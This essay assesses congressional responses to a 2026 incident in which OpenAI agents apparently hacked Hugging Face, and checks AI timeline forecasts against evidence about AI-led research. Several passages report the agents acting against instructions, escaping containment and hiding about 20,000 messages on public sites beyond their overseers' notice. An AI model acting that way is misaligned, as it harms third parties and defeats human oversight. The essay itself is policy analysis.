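Hawley said he wasn't sure that AI would lead to human extinction, but he was sure that companies should pay for the damage their agents caused. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him calling AI agents "a product", whose makers should be responsible if they built it recklessly and it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank.

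The day before the hearing, Hawley announced a plan for a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat, joined him on it. Since Hawley announced the plan before the hearing, the testimony can't have given him the idea. Since 2023, he and Blumenthal had wanted people to be able to sue AI companies.

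Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing law might not be enough because the crime of hacking usually requires intent, and it is hard to say what a company intended when its software acted against instructions. Ted Lieu's office made the same point more bluntly in *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), saying that a person who had done what the agents did would have committed a felony. Ohm also thought negligence and consumer protection law might apply, and a nonprofit had sued OpenAI in California the day before. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

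Ohm wanted strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under Hawley's recklessness standard, a victim would normally have to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, which is difficult the first time something happens. Under strict liability, the victim would have to show only that the agent caused the harm. OpenAI might have escaped a recklessness claim for its first incident, but would find it much harder to escape one for an incident next year.

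Liability addresses Kokotajlo's forecast less well than it addresses the July break-in. A company that expects to build superintelligence in two years may accept the risk of a lawsuit that takes five years, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Liability also does nothing to slow research inside a laboratory until that research harms someone.

Hawley also opposed giving the companies the exemption they wanted from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. "No, to them colluding any further," he said, consistent with his long-standing distrust of large technology companies. The companies would probably need some agreement of that kind to slow down together voluntarily, so his opposition strengthens the case for Kokotajlo's alternative, in which the government sets the limits, though Hawley's liability bill would not set any.

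### China again

Most of the other Republicans disagreed with Hawley about regulation, or at least put China first. Ernst wanted safeguards but also continued development. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Scott repeatedly said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about transparency and incident reporting, which was closer to what the witnesses wanted.

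The division did not entirely follow party lines. Peters, the full committee's senior Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because America could lose its position by slowing down if China didn't impose similar limits. Kim thought there was growing agreement that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. The day before, AI executives had signed a voluntary commitment at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding".

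Gallego replied to Ernst's argument by asking why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would allow rogue AI agents to "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy. In 2024 Toner had told Hawley that the race with China was an all-purpose excuse not to regulate, whereas Gallego's point was about Beijing's own interests. It is a good reason to doubt that China would release agents it could not control, but a weaker reason to expect restraint inside a state-backed laboratory, where officials might believe that they had control.

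According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo argued that slowing American research would also slow China's. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers copy American work, but the American lead would still shrink, though more slowly than people fear.

The senators knew more than in 2024 and asked about more concrete dangers, but the argument about China had hardly changed. Ernst, Scott and Peters heard that automated research might be two years away, and responded with the same concern that Johnson and Torres had expressed in the House in June 2025. A short timeline can be a reason for either caution or speed, because if superintelligence is close, a country has less time both to make it safe and to recover from falling behind.

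### Did the incident do what forecasts had not?

The incident clearly produced faster action than Saunders's testimony. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on superintelligence a year after he testified in September 2024. In July 2026, lawmakers proposed the AI Kill Switch Act while the White House was still monitoring the incident. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that on the same day, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, by auditors the Commerce Department would accredit.

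Some of this work had begun earlier. On 4 June, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on the security of frontier models and AI agents (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*), and Nathaniel Moran introduced his incident reporting bill that month. The incident probably sped up measures that members were already preparing.

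The effect also seemed to fade over the summer. For *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) asked people on Capitol Hill at the start of September whether Congress would respond, and took their answers as a polite no. Twenty representatives had asked the Speaker for open hearings, but a staffer said that such requests had vanished "into the August recess void". Irwin found no committee preparing a hearing. Members were busy with elections, the budget and the war with Iran.

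Hawley opened an investigation less than a week later. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reported that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing continued after the company detected the behaviour. Blumenthal wrote separately to Altman on 9 September. A letter published by Capitol Releases, with the same deadline as Blumenthal's, asks for a list of every incident in which agents escaped containment and why nobody at the company spotted almost 20,000 hidden messages that the agents left on public sites over several weeks.

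The incident and an insider's warning with a rough date both played a part in persuading Hawley. That week Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic, warned on X, though not to Congress, of extinction by the end of the decade. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry, and the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* linked the investigation to Coxon's remark.

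Hawley may simply have found the warning useful. Three weeks later he was still unsure about extinction, and his bill would make sense whether AGI was two years away or thirty. The incident gave him a harm that had already happened to an American company, with a culprit he already distrusted, which Saunders could not.

Bernie Sanders is the clearest case of a legislator acting as though superintelligence were near. In early September, he and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. A senator who expected superintelligence in 2060 would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause now. Irwin reports that essays about the Hugging Face incident had caught Sanders's attention, including one by the investigator Ajeya Cotra. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over, since the agents had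 first gained a foothold inside the company that made them.

Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported beforehand that Cotra was also due to speak at Sanders's private briefing for senators on 16 September. In this case, an incident seems to have changed what a legislator did, with an outside investigator explaining why it mattered. But Sanders does not specialise in defence, and Irwin thought the bill would not advance.

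The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that some Pentagon officials dismissed the extinction warnings as a cyclical panic over data centres. By then Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI.

### Where each forecast stands

The forecasts by Amodei, Saunders and Clark, and those Toner reported, are now between 18 months and three and a half years old, and only one of the forecast periods has fully passed.

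| Witness | Claim | Window closes | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI could supply every missing step in making a biological weapon within two to three years | July 2026 | Closed; broadly supported, but not proved |
| Toner, September 2024 | Some insiders expect AGI in one to three years | September 2025 to September 2027 | The one-year estimate missed; the three-year one is open |
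| Toner, September 2024 | Many insiders expect AGI in 10 or 20 years | 2034 to 2044 | Open |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI "plausible" in as little as three years | September 2027 | Open, with nine months left |
| Saunders, September 2024 | At least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about three years | February or September 2027 | Open |
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027 | About March 2027 | Open; arguably met on a loose definition |
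| Clark, June 2025 | "Truly transformative technology" expected at the end of 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Open, with under four weeks left |

Amodei's forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, almost exactly two years after Amodei testified, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

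Being unable to rule something out does not show that it is possible, and the companies, including Amodei's own, made that judgment themselves. But he had forecast a substantial risk, and two leading developers soon thought the risk substantial enough to restrict their products. The lack of a known large-scale attack doesn't refute him, because he was predicting what AI could do, not whether anyone would use it. His stronger claim under questioning, that the risks were "likely" to arrive in that time, remains hard to assess because nobody outside the laboratories can easily check whether a model would supply every step.

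Among the insiders whose views Toner reported, those with the shortest timelines were wrong, but those who said three years could still be right.

It is unclear whether the recent incidents count toward Saunders's second claim. Hobbhahn called them "our warning shots", and they came within three years of Saunders's resignation. But Saunders meant a system able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has shown that the agents in July could have caused one.

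### How much research AI does now

The best evidence about the remaining dates comes from the companies' measurements of their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work, so "led" does not mean that Claude did a quarter of the research alone.

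OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, used a stricter measure. It estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. People tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so 46% overestimates the share of all such tasks that agents could do. The bias may also hide some progress, since researchers probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. A task of two to four hours is a small part of a research project, and an agent that can do many such tasks might still be unable to choose the project.

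These results look like rapid progress towards Clark's powerful AI and Kokotajlo's automated research, but they don't yet amount to either. OpenAI's researchers still have to finish or correct half of their agents' shorter tasks, so AI is not yet doing what Kokotajlo described.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless moved its dates much earlier on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

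That made Kokotajlo's Senate figure out of date within six weeks. The end of 2028 was 27 months away when he testified. If the chance of success were the same every month, 50% over 27 months would imply this chance by the end of 2027:

1 − 0.5^(15/27) ≈ 32%.

It would be lower if the monthly chance rose over time. "Likely" in 2027 means more than 50%, so this was a large change. A senator could reasonably take it as a sign of how quickly the evidence was arriving, or as a reason not to rely heavily on any figure from a group that could change its mind so fast. Either way, a date that may move by a year in six weeks is a reason to prefer rules that take effect when a capability appears.

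### The case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was much less convinced. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the automation of all work was 2040. (An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which each AI system helps to build a better one.)

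Erdil has argued for years that research depends on experiments as well as researchers. Developers have to test ideas on scarce chips, so even a million AI scientists working without rest would have to wait for results. He also expects useful AI to depend on experience from across the whole economy, which reasoning in a laboratory can't produce.

A simple calculation shows why the slow parts matter. Suppose that AI does 46% of a laboratory's work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The laboratory as a whole becomes only

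1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9 times as fast.

Even at 80% it would be only 5 times as fast. An explosion requires AI to take over nearly everything, including the parts it currently does worst.

The usual reply is that the slow parts are shrinking. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, and better researchers can also design experiments that need fewer chips. Mathematics is an example of how fast a field can change. Hobbhahn cited an unreleased OpenAI model that had produced a computer-checked resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. But a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. The result is good evidence that AI can think of things that people had not, but much weaker evidence about work that can only be tested by trying something and waiting.

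Even someone who takes Erdil's side of the debate in 2026 also gives superhuman AI before 2029 about a 20% chance. That is higher than the minimum Saunders gave the Senate for a similar period, and his testimony was considered alarming.

### Which AGI?

Clark's date is the first that someone will have to judge, and he gave two standards for judging it. His definition of powerful AI required only a major advance on the systems of June 2025, and by that standard it has arrived. The other standard, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," is much higher. Anthropic's March 2025 proposals to the White House described systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, and work on their own for days or weeks. AI now reaches that level in parts of mathematics. Nobody has shown that it does so in most disciplines, and people still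 lead about three quarters of Anthropic's AI research.

If Clark meant the geniuses, his prediction runs until about March 2027 and will probably prove somewhat early. That would count against him more than the same miss would against Saunders, because Clark told LaHood that Anthropic expected the technology at the end of 2026.

Saunders's definition of AGI is harder to meet. The AI Futures Project may be right that by September 2027 a company will have AI that can replace its best researchers, but AI research is a tiny profession. Much of the economically valuable work that the charter refers to is building, caring for people, cooking and driving.

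Altman's looser 2025 definition of AGI arguably describes the models already on sale. Russell's definition, the strictest, would exclude a system that excelled at proving theorems but could not fold laundry.

A legislator cannot use any of these definitions to determine when AI becomes dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not meet the charter's definition or Russell's.
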